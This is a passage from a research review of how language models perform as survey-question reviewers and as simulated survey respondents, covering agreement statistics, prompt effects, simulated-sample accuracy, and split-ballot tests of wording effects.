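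These percentages make GPT-4 look better than it was. The students flagged problems in about 24% of their decisions, so a reviewer who left the whole checklist blank would have agreed with them about 76% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 did. The same reviewer would have agreed with the expert on about 55% of decisions.

The paper also reports Gwet's AC1, a measure that tries to remove agreement due to chance. If *p* is the observed share of agreement and *c* the share expected by chance, then

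AC1 = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *c* = 2*π*(1 − *π*)

and *π* is the average of the two reviewers' flagging rates. A score of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For implied socially acceptable answers, GPT-4 and the expert agreed only on the 47 questions that neither flagged, so *p* is 0.40. Their flagging rates were 1/118 and 70/118, which makes *π* 0.30 and *c* 0.42. AC1 is therefore about −0.04, or no better than chance.

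Across all decisions, AC1 was 0.36 between GPT-4 and the expert, 0.38 between the students and the expert, and 0.62 between GPT-4 and the students. AC1 can be high simply because neither reviewer flags much. Based on the overall flagging rates, the blank checklist would have an AC1 of about 0.70 with the students, higher than GPT-4's.

Hit rates and unconfirmed flags are a better guide. About 75% of GPT-4's flags matched one of the expert's, compared with 69% of the students' flags. Random flags would have matched about 45% of the time, because the expert flagged 45% of all decisions. GPT-4's flags were therefore more accurate than chance, and its overall hit rate was low largely because it flagged so little. With a prompt that encouraged more flags, it might well find more of the faults, though probably with more false alarms. The problem seems deeper for implied acceptable answers, since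 GPT-4 missed even the clearest cases.

However, the expert's verdict doesn't settle whether a flag was correct. She called 110 of the 118 questions vague, so nearly any flag for vagueness would have matched hers, and the 53 matches out of GPT-4's 56 flags are almost no evidence of its judgement. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that her verdicts are not ground truth and may include many unnecessary flags. They also cite Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth, who warned that the QAS may encourage reviewers to report too many problems.

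Two more experts reviewed 30 of the questions, and the results depended heavily on the choice of expert. The main expert flagged an average of 11.3 problems in these questions, and the others flagged 10.6 and 7.3. The most lenient expert was closer to the students, who flagged 6.5, than to either of the other experts. Any two experts agreed on 71% to 73% of decisions, only slightly more than the average of 69% between the models and the experts. On average, the main expert had not flagged 32% of the problems that the other experts flagged, compared with 28% of those that the models flagged.

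GPT-4 flagged problems with sensitivity less often than any human reviewer, so its low rate does not depend on which expert's answers are treated as correct. In these 30 questions, it answered "yes" to 10% of the sensitivity decisions, while every human reviewer, including a research assistant with no training in questionnaire design, did so for at least 25%.

The students in the comparison were reviewing their own questions, and knowing what they meant may have kept them from noticing ambiguities. But they were also doing an assignment about finding problems, so they may have looked harder than an ordinary author would. These influences may roughly cancel out, since the research assistant, who had written none of the questions, flagged nearly as many problems as the students did.

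### A newer model on 30 questions

In May 2026 Roberts and colleagues gave the same 30 questions to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It flagged 6.1 problems per question, compared with GPT-4's 4.3. The difference was much larger in the measurement-bias group, where Claude matched 62% of the main expert's flags and GPT-4 matched 21%. The novices averaged 42% and the experts 67%. Claude was also better than GPT-4 at identifying which parts of the checklist gave the most trouble. It did less well on some purely linguistic faults, and the expert left more of its flags unconfirmed.

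This is important evidence against treating GPT-4's blind spot as a limit of all language models. A model that works only from text can apparently recognise many of the questions that an expert considers sensitive or likely to strain memory. But the 62% is an average over five decisions, and the expert raised only about 40 flags in total for the three about sensitivity. The published averages also do not show how often Claude caught questions that imply an acceptable answer, the fault that GPT-4 missed completely.

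The models were also run in different setups. The researchers ran GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface and Claude in Claude Code, a tool built for programming work, and they ran each model only once. They had revised the prompt on GPT-4, which should have given GPT-4 an advantage if anything. The paper is also inconsistent about which models were used. The text and other tables name GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the note to the table of flagging rates names GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The note may be left over from an earlier draft. If it is right, the improvement came from a 2024 model and is weak evidence about 2026 models.

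### Prompts that ask for faults

Earlier studies gave a different impression of GPT-4. *ChatGPTest* (Olivos and Liu, 2024) proposed adding GPT feedback as a stage before pretesting on people. According to Roberts and colleagues, it compared GPT-4's comments with expert judgements on seven features that make a question hard to understand, such as rare words and complicated syntax. GPT-4 was good at finding problems and suggesting improvements, but did not always agree with the expert. The test covered only comprehension, so it could not have revealed GPT-4's weakness on sensitive wording and implied acceptable answers.

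In *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, Metheney and Yehle (2025) gave 262 existing questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the ordinary ChatGPT website between September and December 2023. The questions came from a Gallup survey of employees, the World Values Survey and a survey of local government. They asked for "up to 5 features of the question" that could make respondents interpret it differently, and either gave the model no role or told it to act as a survey design expert or a linguist. People then sorted the comments into 11 types of problem, and one of the two researchers reviewed the questions herself for comparison.

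The models and the author agreed on about 80% of the decisions about whether a question had a given problem. In about 15%, only the model reported the problem, and in about 5%, only the author did. GPT-4 reported more types of problem than GPT-3.5 and was 15 percentage points more likely to call a question leading or biasing. Some of these additional reports may have been wrong, because GPT-4 also reported more problems that the author did not.

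GPT-4 therefore seemed to flag too many faults in this study and too few in the later one. The human reviewers had different standards, and the model may have changed between 2023 and 2025, but the prompts probably explain much of the difference. The QAS prompt required a separate "yes" or "no" for each of 27 faults, so a reviewer could report none. Metheney and Yehle's prompt was worded as if the question had faults, and it gave no instruction for a question that had none.

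The prompts asked for "up to 5" comments, but the models gave five for every combination of question and prompt, however good the question was. If a question has two real faults, at least three of its five comments must repeat those faults, stray from the task or describe faults that do not exist. If it has no faults, all five comments are unnecessary. The number in the prompt therefore determines much of the false-alarm rate.

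The order of the comments is consistent with this explanation. If a type of comment were equally likely to appear anywhere in the list, its average position would be 3. Comments about double-barrelled questions had an average position of 2.4, and comments about vague terms 2.5. One common kind of off-task comment explained why people might *answer* differently, for example because they work in technology, instead of why they might *understand* the question differently. These comments had an average position of 4.2, and Metheney and Yehle suggest that the models may have produced them only to fill the remaining places.

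The obvious way to reduce padding is to tell the model that it may report no faults. Asking for only three comments would be less satisfactory, because it would probably also remove many comments about sensitivity, which came late in the list, at an average position of 4.15. GPT-4 rarely produced these comments when it had to decide each point separately.

An open request for problems needs a limit, because almost any word can seem vague to someone looking for vagueness. Even "Do you own a car?" leaves open whether a leased car counts. In Metheney and Yehle's study, 98% of the sets of five comments mentioned a vague term, and the researchers decided the category was too broad to interpret. A useful reviewer has to judge whether a vague term would confuse enough respondents to matter, and neither the 2023 prompt nor a yes/no checklist requires that judgement.

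The role assigned in the prompt had a smaller effect. Calling the model a survey design expert made it about 5 percentage points more likely to mention a double-barrelled question and 6 points more likely to mention the answer options. It also reduced off-task comments about why people's answers differ. Calling the model a linguist made comments about syntax more likely.

### Faults in the text and faults in the situation

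GPT-4 was generally more reliable at finding faults in wording, such as long or awkward sentences, than faults that need social judgement. It nearly matched the students on complex wording, with fewer unconfirmed flags, but of the 81 questions in which the expert found an undefined technical term, it caught 23 and the students caught 44. The evidence is also mixed on double-barrelled questions, which should count as a wording fault too. The ChatGPT models of 2023 tended to list this fault early when they mentioned it at all, yet GPT-4 found only one of the expert's 30 cases with the checklist. A model may therefore miss a fault even when it is easy to define.

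Other faults depend on what respondents would feel or want to say. "How often do you give to charity?" is a simple sentence, but a reviewer has to know that generosity is admired to see why people might exaggerate. To judge whether a list of answers is complete, a reviewer needs some idea of what people would answer without it. Human experts also disagree about such faults. GPT-4 was poor at noticing both kinds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have been much better at noticing faults like the one in the charity question. General claims about what language models can notice therefore need to name the model.

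Some faults depend on information that is not in the question's text and that social judgement cannot supply. One of the 2023 models flagged a question for wrongly assuming that the respondent had no passport. This was a reasonable objection to the question in isolation, but it was wrong because an earlier question in the survey had already filtered out people who had one. Testing questions one at a time also prevents a model from detecting question-order effects, although some of the 2023 comments included warnings that earlier questions might influence the answer. A reviewer should get the whole questionnaire, including the rules about who sees each question.

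The tests contain little about leading questions. The QAS-99 has no separate item for whether a question is leading or presents only one side, and its nearest item concerns socially acceptable answers. Metheney and Yehle had a category for leading or biasing questions, but its results are hard to interpret. The models used it 15 percentage points more often for the World Values Survey than for the local government survey, probably because the World Values Survey often asks people whether they agree with a statement, such as "The only acceptable religion is my religion". Flagging that format is sensible because of acquiescence, but a model can do so by recognising the words "agree" and "statement", without noticing anything slanted in the statement itself.

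Both designs also measure success by what researchers consider a fault, which may differ from what respondents find difficult. Hinck, King and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, point out that survey researchers apply rules for simple, unbiased wording but seldom test whether they have applied them successfully. They say the best available check is a detailed conversation with the respondent after the question. Roberts and colleagues cite comparisons by Maitland and Presser in which checklists predicted problems in the field less well than expert review and cognitive interviews did. A model that matched the QAS expert perfectly would have the same weakness.

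A more direct test of whether models can recognise non-neutral wording would use questions from past split-ballot experiments. Researchers could show a model both versions of a question and ask whether people would answer them differently, and in which direction. They could then compare the model's answers with the experimental results, using pairs that made no difference as controls. Famous pairs such as "allow" and "forbid" would be unsuitable because a model may remember the result from a textbook, but unpublished experiments would avoid that problem.

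## Comparisons of simulated respondents with real survey data

Simulating a respondent requires an accurate idea of what a particular kind of person thinks, which reviewing a question does not. Researchers usually test a model's accuracy by giving it questions from surveys that real people have already answered and comparing the results. The same simulated sample can look excellent or useless depending on what they compare.

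### How to build a simulated sample

Most studies follow much the same procedure. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, set theirs out in full:

1. They drew 14,000 real people from the European Social Survey, 500 in each of 28 countries.
2. They turned each person's recorded answers into a persona prompt. It gave the person's country, nine circumstances such as age, schooling and health, and the person's ratings of 21 values, such as following traditions or caring for nature.
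3. They asked the model one survey question, listed the options, and told it to return only one of them.
4. A program converted each reply into the survey's numeric code. With 15 questions for each persona, this made 210,000 answers per model.
5. They compared the simulated answers with those that the same 14,000 people had given.

None of the 15 questions appeared in the persona, and each one went into a new conversation.

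Because every simulated respondent has a real counterpart, researchers can compare much more than the overall result. Suppose that six people rate their worry about crime from 1 to 5, and that three simulated samples answer the same question:

| | Real answers | Everyone in the middle | Answers reversed | Group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Villager 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
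| Villager 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| City dweller 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| City dweller 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| City dweller 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 1.29 | 0 | 1.29 | 1 |

All three simulated samples have the right average, and each matches the real answers of exactly two of the six people. One sample gives everyone the middle answer, which removes all disagreement. Another reverses the answers, which reproduces their distribution perfectly but wrongly makes villagers more worried than city dwellers. The third gives everyone their group's average, which preserves the difference between village and city but removes disagreement within each group. Where people live explains 60% of the variance in the real answers and 100% in this third sample.

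### The first studies

According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Lisa Argyle and colleagues coined the term "silicon sampling" in 2023. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 short backstories based on real participants in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), a series of surveys of American voters, and created one simulated subject for each participant.

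*AI-generated survey data*, a page of research notes, reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and real presidential votes. These are tetrachoric correlations, which assume that a continuous leaning underlies each two-way choice and are usually higher than ordinary correlations. GPT-3 also reproduced the associations between variables. Cramér's V, which measures the association between two categorical variables on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human value by only 0.026 on average. In the strictest test, GPT-3 received 11 of a person's answers and had to supply a twelfth, but Ku and colleagues point out that the evaluation still compared overall patterns, not individual answers.

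Presidential votes were relatively easy to simulate because the profiles included party and ideology, which largely determine how Americans vote. The results are therefore weaker evidence of accuracy on questions that don't divide people by party.

Also in 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues studied whose opinions a model's answers reflect. According to *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026), they compared model and human answers to 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers must move along the scale on average to turn one response distribution into the other. If a fifth of the answers must move one step, the distance is 0.2. Ku and colleagues summarise the finding as model opinions clustering around those of younger and more liberal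 people. A model's own answers are therefore a poor estimate of public opinion, and a persona prompt has to move them away from that starting point.

Bisbee (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, tested ChatGPT on ratings of 11 social and political groups. The averages were close to those in the ANES, but the answers varied less than real ones. The standard error of an average is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *n* is their number. If a model halves the standard deviation, the margin of error will be half what it should be, and the analyst will be too confident. According to Suchecki and Florès, the results also changed with the wording of the prompt and the date of the test, so a researcher repeating the study later might not get the same data.

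### Getting an answer out of the model

GPT-3 and the ChatGPT of 2023 are long superseded, but these studies also left a problem of method. A language model can write anything, and the researcher needs one of the listed options. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting it. They used ten open models and four American and German surveys, and generated 32 million simulated answers. The methods are variations on four approaches:

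- read the probabilities of the first token, as Argyle's and Santurkar's studies did;
- restrict the output so that the model can produce only a listed option;
- have the model state a probability for every option;
- let the model answer freely, then have it classify its own reply.

The method used to obtain a model's answer can make a large difference to its accuracy. Ahnert and colleagues scored individual predictions from 0 to 1 with a measure that gives rare and common answers equal weight. Restricting the output to one answer option, instead of reading first-token probabilities, raised the score by 0.15 for the 2016 American presidential vote and by 0.24 for the 2017 German vote. For seven Pew questions on social change, the gain was not statistically significant.

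Having the models state probabilities worked best overall for reproducing the answers of whole groups. It reduced the share of answers assigned to the wrong party by about 30 percentage points for the 2025 German election, but by only about 3 points for the American vote, which was not significant. Letting the models reason at length before answering did not consistently help.

First-token probabilities were also unstable. When the researchers relabelled or reversed the options, agreement between the larger models' answers was 0.27 with this method and 0.74 with restricted output, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. These problems may not affect the GPT-3 results, because GPT-3 was built only to continue text. The ten models had all been trained further to follow instructions, which may make their first-token probabilities a worse guide.

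A method that suits one model can fail with another. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that asking models for probabilities brought their response distributions much closer to those of humans. But the small Llama 3.1 8B gave unusable output 85% of the time with this method on questions from the World Values Survey, many of which have ten-point scales. A study that dropped those replies without reporting it would describe only the remaining 15% of its sample.

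Suchecki and Florès describe a more elaborate method, which PyMC Labs developed with the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive. The model writes a free-text comment on a product, and software converts the comment into a rating by comparing its meaning with a reference statement for each point on the scale. Across 57 product surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method reproduced the ranking of products by purchase intent at about 90% of the reliability that people achieve when asked twice. That is a good result for choosing between products, but the ranking can be correct even when the simulated percentages are wrong.

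Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporean respondents 30 times each. Asking all the survey questions in a single request cost half as much as using separate requests and matched the human data at least as well, but it can introduce question-order effects.

### Overall results

The most thorough recent comparison is unfavourable to simulated respondents. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, to repeat nearly 300 questions from three surveys of American adults. The simulated percentages differed from the human ones by an average of 12 points, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of questions. Chance explains little of this, because the surveys had sample sizes of between 3,398 and 6,700 people (Pew Research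 Center, *Methodology*, 2026), for which the usual margin of error is about 2 points.

The design was also fairly favorable to the model. Each simulated respondent was a "digital twin" of a real panel member who had also completed a long survey about politics, and Pew weighted the twins as it would real respondents.

Some of the worst misses concerned recent events. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) gives these figures for approval of President Trump:

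| | Real, January 2026 | Simulated, January 2026 | Real, April 2026 | Simulated, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 46% | 34% | 46% |
| Democrats and leaners | 6% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Republicans and leaners | 72% | 88% | 69% | 88% |

The Democratic figures are close, but the model missed the decline among Republicans. Trump's real approval had last been about 46% in early 2025, so the model may have relied on old information. Pew found such errors especially common, though not universal, when events had happened after the model's training data ended. A twin built from a person's answers last year also cannot show that the person has since changed their mind.

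Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists 23 questions from the January survey on which Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or both came within 5 points of the survey result. The topics include retirement accounts, satisfaction with the country, the cost of housing and Trump's approval. GPT-5.1 must have been the one within 5 points on Trump's approval, because Claude was 9 points out. The two models often succeeded on different questions, so a pollster without human data would not know which model was accurate.

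Chen and colleagues are more positive about overall results. They tested two Claude models and two Llama models on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. On the American questions, the models' stated probabilities had a Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers of 0.011 to 0.023, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Chen and colleagues call this essentially the human distribution. But the scale is misleading, because on a two-option question that divides people evenly, a divergence of 0.011 corresponds to an error of about 12 percentage points, and 0.023 to about 18. The models' errors may therefore be similar in size to those behind Pew's discouraging result.

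Simulated polls can be checked against election results rather than another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls with the results of 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the simulated polls and 6.4 for averages of real polls on the same day. Verasight sells access to human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in real polls doing better. Even so, the difference is smaller than one might expect from Pew's figures, perhaps because party loyalty decides most votes.

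The errors are also systematic. Suchecki and Florès's simulated respondents reported more interest in politics, more personal responsibility for reducing climate change and stronger support for reducing income differences than the real Europeans they were based on. The average size of the shift, regardless of direction, was 0.44 standard deviations for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès note that the pattern resembles social desirability bias, but life satisfaction, another subject on which people may want to look good, hardly shifted.

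### Individual answers

A simulated sample might match a survey's overall percentages and still assign the wrong answers to individual respondents. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared their four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the General Social Survey, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly. The best model did equally well, and an ordinary regression on the same demographics reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, models asked for a single answer were right 17% to 25% of the time, compared with 39% for the table.

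The second result understates the models' accuracy because it counts an answer of 7 on a ten-point scale as a complete failure when the person said 8. Measured by distance, the best model missed by an average of 1.83 points and the table by 1.74. The table contains other people's answers to the same question, so nobody can build one for a question that no survey has asked. A model that matches the table without such data is therefore useful. However, the models' training data may have included published results from these surveys.

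Ku and colleagues gave models more information about each respondent. They used a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Each persona included five demographic facts and the person's answers to 28 questions, and the model predicted the answers to 14 others. The best of three open models, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 52.1% of the time. A random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, reached 58.3% after training on data from about 960 other respondents.

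Ku and colleagues emphasise that the model came within about 6 points of the forest with no training on this population. But always choosing the most common answer would have been right 46.6% of the time. The model improved on that by 5.5 points and the forest by 11.7, so the model's gain was slightly less than half the forest's. The prompts also included population-level response distributions, which a researcher hoping to avoid a survey would not normally have.

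Accuracy depended more on the question's subject than on the model. The language models averaged 67% accuracy on a question about which party would best improve welfare, and the random forest 66%. On an 11-point scale from independence to unification with China, the language models averaged 23% and the random forest 56%. Training models to avoid sensitive topics might partly explain this gap, but removing the safety training lowered one model's accuracy on this question from 28% to 19% and raised another's from 12% to about 19%.

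Simulated respondents can be more accurate when their personas are more detailed. Ku and colleagues cite work by Joon Sung Park and others, who based simulated people on two-hour interviews and scored 85% on the General Social Survey. This score is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so if people repeat 80% of their answers, a score of 85% means the model gets 68% right. The method requires a long interview with every person it simulates.

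Suchecki and Florès's personas contained 31 facts about each person. Simulated answers based on these personas correlated with the real individuals' answers at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Even a good statistical prediction from the same facts would reach only about 0.44, because people with the same profile often answer differently. The models therefore predicted answers less accurately than the personas allowed, but the personas also lacked most of the information that determines an individual's answer.

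### Too little variety, and too much difference between groups

Real people who fit the same description give different answers, and simulated ones mostly don't. Suchecki and Florès measured this by dividing the variance of the answers into a part that the persona explains and a part that it doesn't. They set the total variance of the real answers to each question at 1 and averaged over the 15 questions:

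| | Explained by the persona | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

They call this over-determination. It differs from a simple loss of spread, because Gemini's answers varied more than the real ones on 6 of the 15 questions, but the extra variation followed the persona. The invented sample above, made up of group averages, has the same fault in an extreme form.

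Measurement error explains part of the gap between people and models, since people answer somewhat inconsistently and a persona can't predict that. But it can't be the main explanation, because even if half of the variance in human answers were random error, the persona would explain only about 38% of the rest, compared with roughly 70% of the variance in each model's answers. Asking a model the same questions again does not restore the missing variety. When Suchecki and Florès questioned 1,000 GPT-5-mini personas three times, the variation between runs was only 12% of the unexplained variation among people.

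The models relied on whichever facts in the persona were closest in meaning to the question. When GPT-5-mini answered a question about worry over climate change, the person's rating of caring for nature accounted for 70% of the predictable variation. On personal responsibility for climate change, that rating accounted for 62% in GPT-5-mini and 25% among real people, for whom country mattered more. The prompt may have encouraged this reliance, because it always listed the person's values just before the question. When the researchers removed the three most influential facts, the variation explained by the persona fell by only about half, because the model relied on other facts instead.

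The same tendency exaggerates differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% in the simulations of Chen and colleagues. The exaggeration was milder in Pew's simulation, where Republicans' approval of Trump in April 2026 was 80 points higher than Democrats', compared with a real gap of 64 points. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that Pew's simulation generally exaggerated differences between demographic groups.

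A request for one best guess can produce this exaggeration even if the model's estimates for each group are accurate. Suppose that 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals would say yes. The best guess is "yes" for every conservative and "no" for every liberal, so group membership explains all of the variance in the simulated answers, compared with 4% in the real ones. Chen and colleagues' single-answer prompt did ask the model to predict how "this specific person" would answer.

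Some of the smaller exaggerations in that study may also be due to chance. Even when *k* groups do not really differ, group membership will appear to explain about (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) of the variance in a sample of *n* people. With about 100 simulated people per question and seven political groups, this comes to 6%. The typical exaggeration on the American questions was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. Chance cannot explain the result for banks, but it weakens the claim that nearly every question shows stereotyping.

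Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) also found near-unanimity where real opinion is divided. Among simulated Americans, 98% said that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real Americans. All of the simulated respondents said that China's influence in the world was growing, compared with 62% of real ones. On other questions, the simulated respondents avoided the ends of the scale. When asked how well "keeps his promises" describes Trump, 3% of them said "not at all well", compared with 40% of real respondents. As in Kang's pilot, near-unanimous answers could hide a wording effect.

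Other prediction methods also reduce variance. In the Taiwanese study, the standard deviation of the predictions averaged 84% to 85% of that in the real data for the two more accurate language models, 67% for Google's Gemma 3, and 72% for the random forest. Any method that predicts the most likely answer will understate how much people differ. Researchers usually know that a random forest's output is a set of predictions, but a silicon sample looks like a set of survey responses.

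### Combinations of answers

A respondent also has to make sense as a whole. Someone who attends church every week and says that religion is unimportant is unusual, even if each answer is common. Kumagae and Kaneko tested whether simulated samples contain the same kinds of people as real ones. They took 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 ANES, and treated each respondent's full set of answers as one point. For every real respondent they found the nearest simulated one, and then calculated a "respondent coverage gap":

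gap = *d*(real to simulated)/*d*(real to other real)

Here *d* is the distance within which 95% of real respondents have their nearest neighbour. A gap of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as a second human sample would, and a larger gap means it leaves out more kinds of people.

| | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with correlated answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |
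| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

Drawing each answer independently from the real percentages covered the population better than any of the six models did, even though this method ignores every connection between a person's opinions. Llama 3.3 70B produced simulated respondents who were too typical, while on the ANES, GPT-5.4-nano produced some whose combinations of answers were unlike those of any real respondent. Lam and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.4 gave moderately accurate averages for Singapore but distorted the relations between opinions.

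This comparison disadvantages the language models, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the statistical methods to the same human answers used for the test. Most of the language models were also small, and each prompt normally included at most three of the simulated person's earlier answers. Including all of them reduced the gap for every model. Stronger models and more reasoning also reduced the gap in some cases, and a few gaps were then slightly smaller than the one for independent draws. None was as small as the gap for the statistical model with correlated answers. Generating more simulated respondents reduced the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, three of the models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey.

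Kumagae and Kaneko also adjusted the simulated answers until the percentages on every question matched the human ones. On the World Values Survey, the gap fell to between 1.13 and 1.15, slightly smaller than the gap for independent draws, so the original gap came partly from wrong percentages and partly from wrong combinations of answers. Researchers can make this correction only if they already know the real percentages, which are usually what the survey is meant to measure.

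## Experiments that change wording and answer format

Even when a simulated sample matches a survey's percentages, a change of wording can affect its answers differently from how it would affect people's answers. Only a split-ballot experiment can reveal this difference.

### A split-ballot test of nine models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, applied this design to opinion questions that Pew had put to its panel of American adults. They altered the questions in five ways that had changed people's answers in earlier research:

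| Effect | Change to the question | What people tend to do | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | A choice between two positions becomes a yes/no question suggesting the first | Agree with the suggestion | 176 |
| Forbid/allow | A question about allowing something becomes one about forbidding it | Say no to "allow" more often than yes to "forbid" | 40 |
| Response order | The options run in reverse | Favour options near the top | 271 |
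| Opinion floating | "Don't know" joins a scale that has a middle option | Leave the middle for "don't know" | 126 |
| Odd/even scale | The scale has no middle option | Move to the mild options on either side | 126 |

These make up 739 of the 2,578 pairs. The other 1,839 were controls, which added one of three kinds of misspelling to the original questions: a wrong letter, two swapped letters, or a scramble of all the letters between a word's first and last. A model that imitates people should react to the five changes in the table but not to the misspellings.

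The nine models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the chat version of each, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Solar, which is the largest Llama 2 with extra training in following instructions. Each model answered every question 50 times at a temperature of 1, choosing from lettered options.

One acquiescence pair asked whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The altered version began "Wouldn't you agree that" and suggested "more united". Suppose that a model chose "more united" in 20 of its 50 answers to the original and said "yes" in 27 of its 50 answers to the altered version. The shift is then

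27/50 − 20/50 = 54% − 40% = +14 percentage points.

With so few draws, the standard error of this difference is about 10 points, so a single pair is weak evidence. Tjuatja and colleagues therefore averaged the shifts over all pairs of the same type and tested whether the average differed from zero. If the draws were the only source of error, averaging over 176 pairs would reduce the standard error to less than 1 point.

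### What moved the answers

The table gives the average shifts in percentage points, with brackets around those that were not statistically significant. Tjuatja and colleagues treat a positive shift as human-like.

| Model | Acquiescence | Forbid/allow | Response order | Opinion floating | Odd/even scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.9 | −60.4 | 24.9 | 4.3 | (1.1) |
| Llama 2 13B | −11.9 | −55.1 | 45.8 | 4.1 | −3.5 |
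| Llama 2 70B | 7.3 | −42.2 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | (1.1) | (−7.1) | −9.8 | (−1.3) | 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | (1.9) | (−7.3) | −9.3 | (−0.2) | 21.3 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 11.1 | (4.0) | (−0.5) | 1.6 | 26.5 |
| Solar | 18.5 | (6.8) | −9.7 | 1.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 25.3 | (−2.7) | −11.9 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 6.5 | (8.6) | −11.1 | (0.1) | (2.0) |

No model matched the human pattern on all five effects. Llama 2 70B came closest, matching four, but its forbid/allow shift was large and in the wrong direction. The printed formula for response order does not clearly measure primacy, so the response-order shifts are hard to interpret. The conclusion holds without them, because no model matched all of the other four effects.

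Every model also reacted to at least one kind of misspelling. When the researchers scrambled the letters in the acquiescence questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's choice of the first option fell by 28.7 points, about five times the size of its reaction to the suggestive wording. For Llama 2 70B, the paper's text reports reactions to misspellings on three of the five sets of questions, but the full results show a significant reaction only on the forbid/allow questions. The evidence that people ignore such changes comes from research on reading, which shows that they can understand a misspelt question, but not quite that they would give the same answers to a survey full of errors.

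The chat versions of Llama 2 had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The chat versions were generally less sensitive than the base models to changes in wording and more sensitive to misspellings. Misspellings had a significant effect on both versions in 29 comparisons. The effect was larger in the chat model in 23 of them, and on average it was 81% larger.

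The chat models may seem less sensitive to the word "forbid" only because later training weakened a habit of choosing A or "yes". A model that always chose A would score −100 on the forbid/allow questions, because A means "yes" to both allowing and forbidding. It would score 0 on acquiescence, where A stands for the same opinion in both versions. The habit could therefore account for most of the base models' forbid/allow shifts of −42 to −60.

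People who are sure of an opinion are less easily moved by wording. To look for the same relationship in models, Tjuatja and colleagues measured uncertainty from the spread of the 50 answers to the original question:

uncertainty = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ / log₂ *n*

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers for option *i* and *n* is the number of options. On a two-option question, an even split scores 1, a 45–5 split scores 0.47 and a unanimous answer scores 0. They report no relationship between uncertainty and the size of the shift in seven of the nine models, and a weak one in the other two.

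Accuracy on the original questions also did not predict human-like reactions to the altered ones. The two GPT-3.5 models were almost equally close to the American response distributions, but their reactions to the altered questions were quite different from each other.

Some of the altered questions were poor tests of the effects they were meant to measure. "Wouldn't you agree" is a leading phrase, so it tests more than the tendency to agree with a plain statement. One forbid/allow pair asked whether it is good for American colleges to accept international students and whether colleges should be forbidden from accepting them. Someone could reasonably say no to both. When a scale loses its middle option, anyone who would have chosen it has to pick another answer, so the chat models' large odd/even shifts may mainly reflect that they had often chosen the middle.

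Tjuatja and colleagues also took the expected directions of change from earlier studies of human respondents and did not put the altered questions to people themselves. They could therefore check whether the models' answers shifted in the expected direction on average, but not how much people's answers to these questions would have shifted, if at all. All the questions were in English and about American topics, and all nine models are long superseded. The researchers tried GPT-4 but could rarely get a valid answer from it.

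### Bias, instability and resistance

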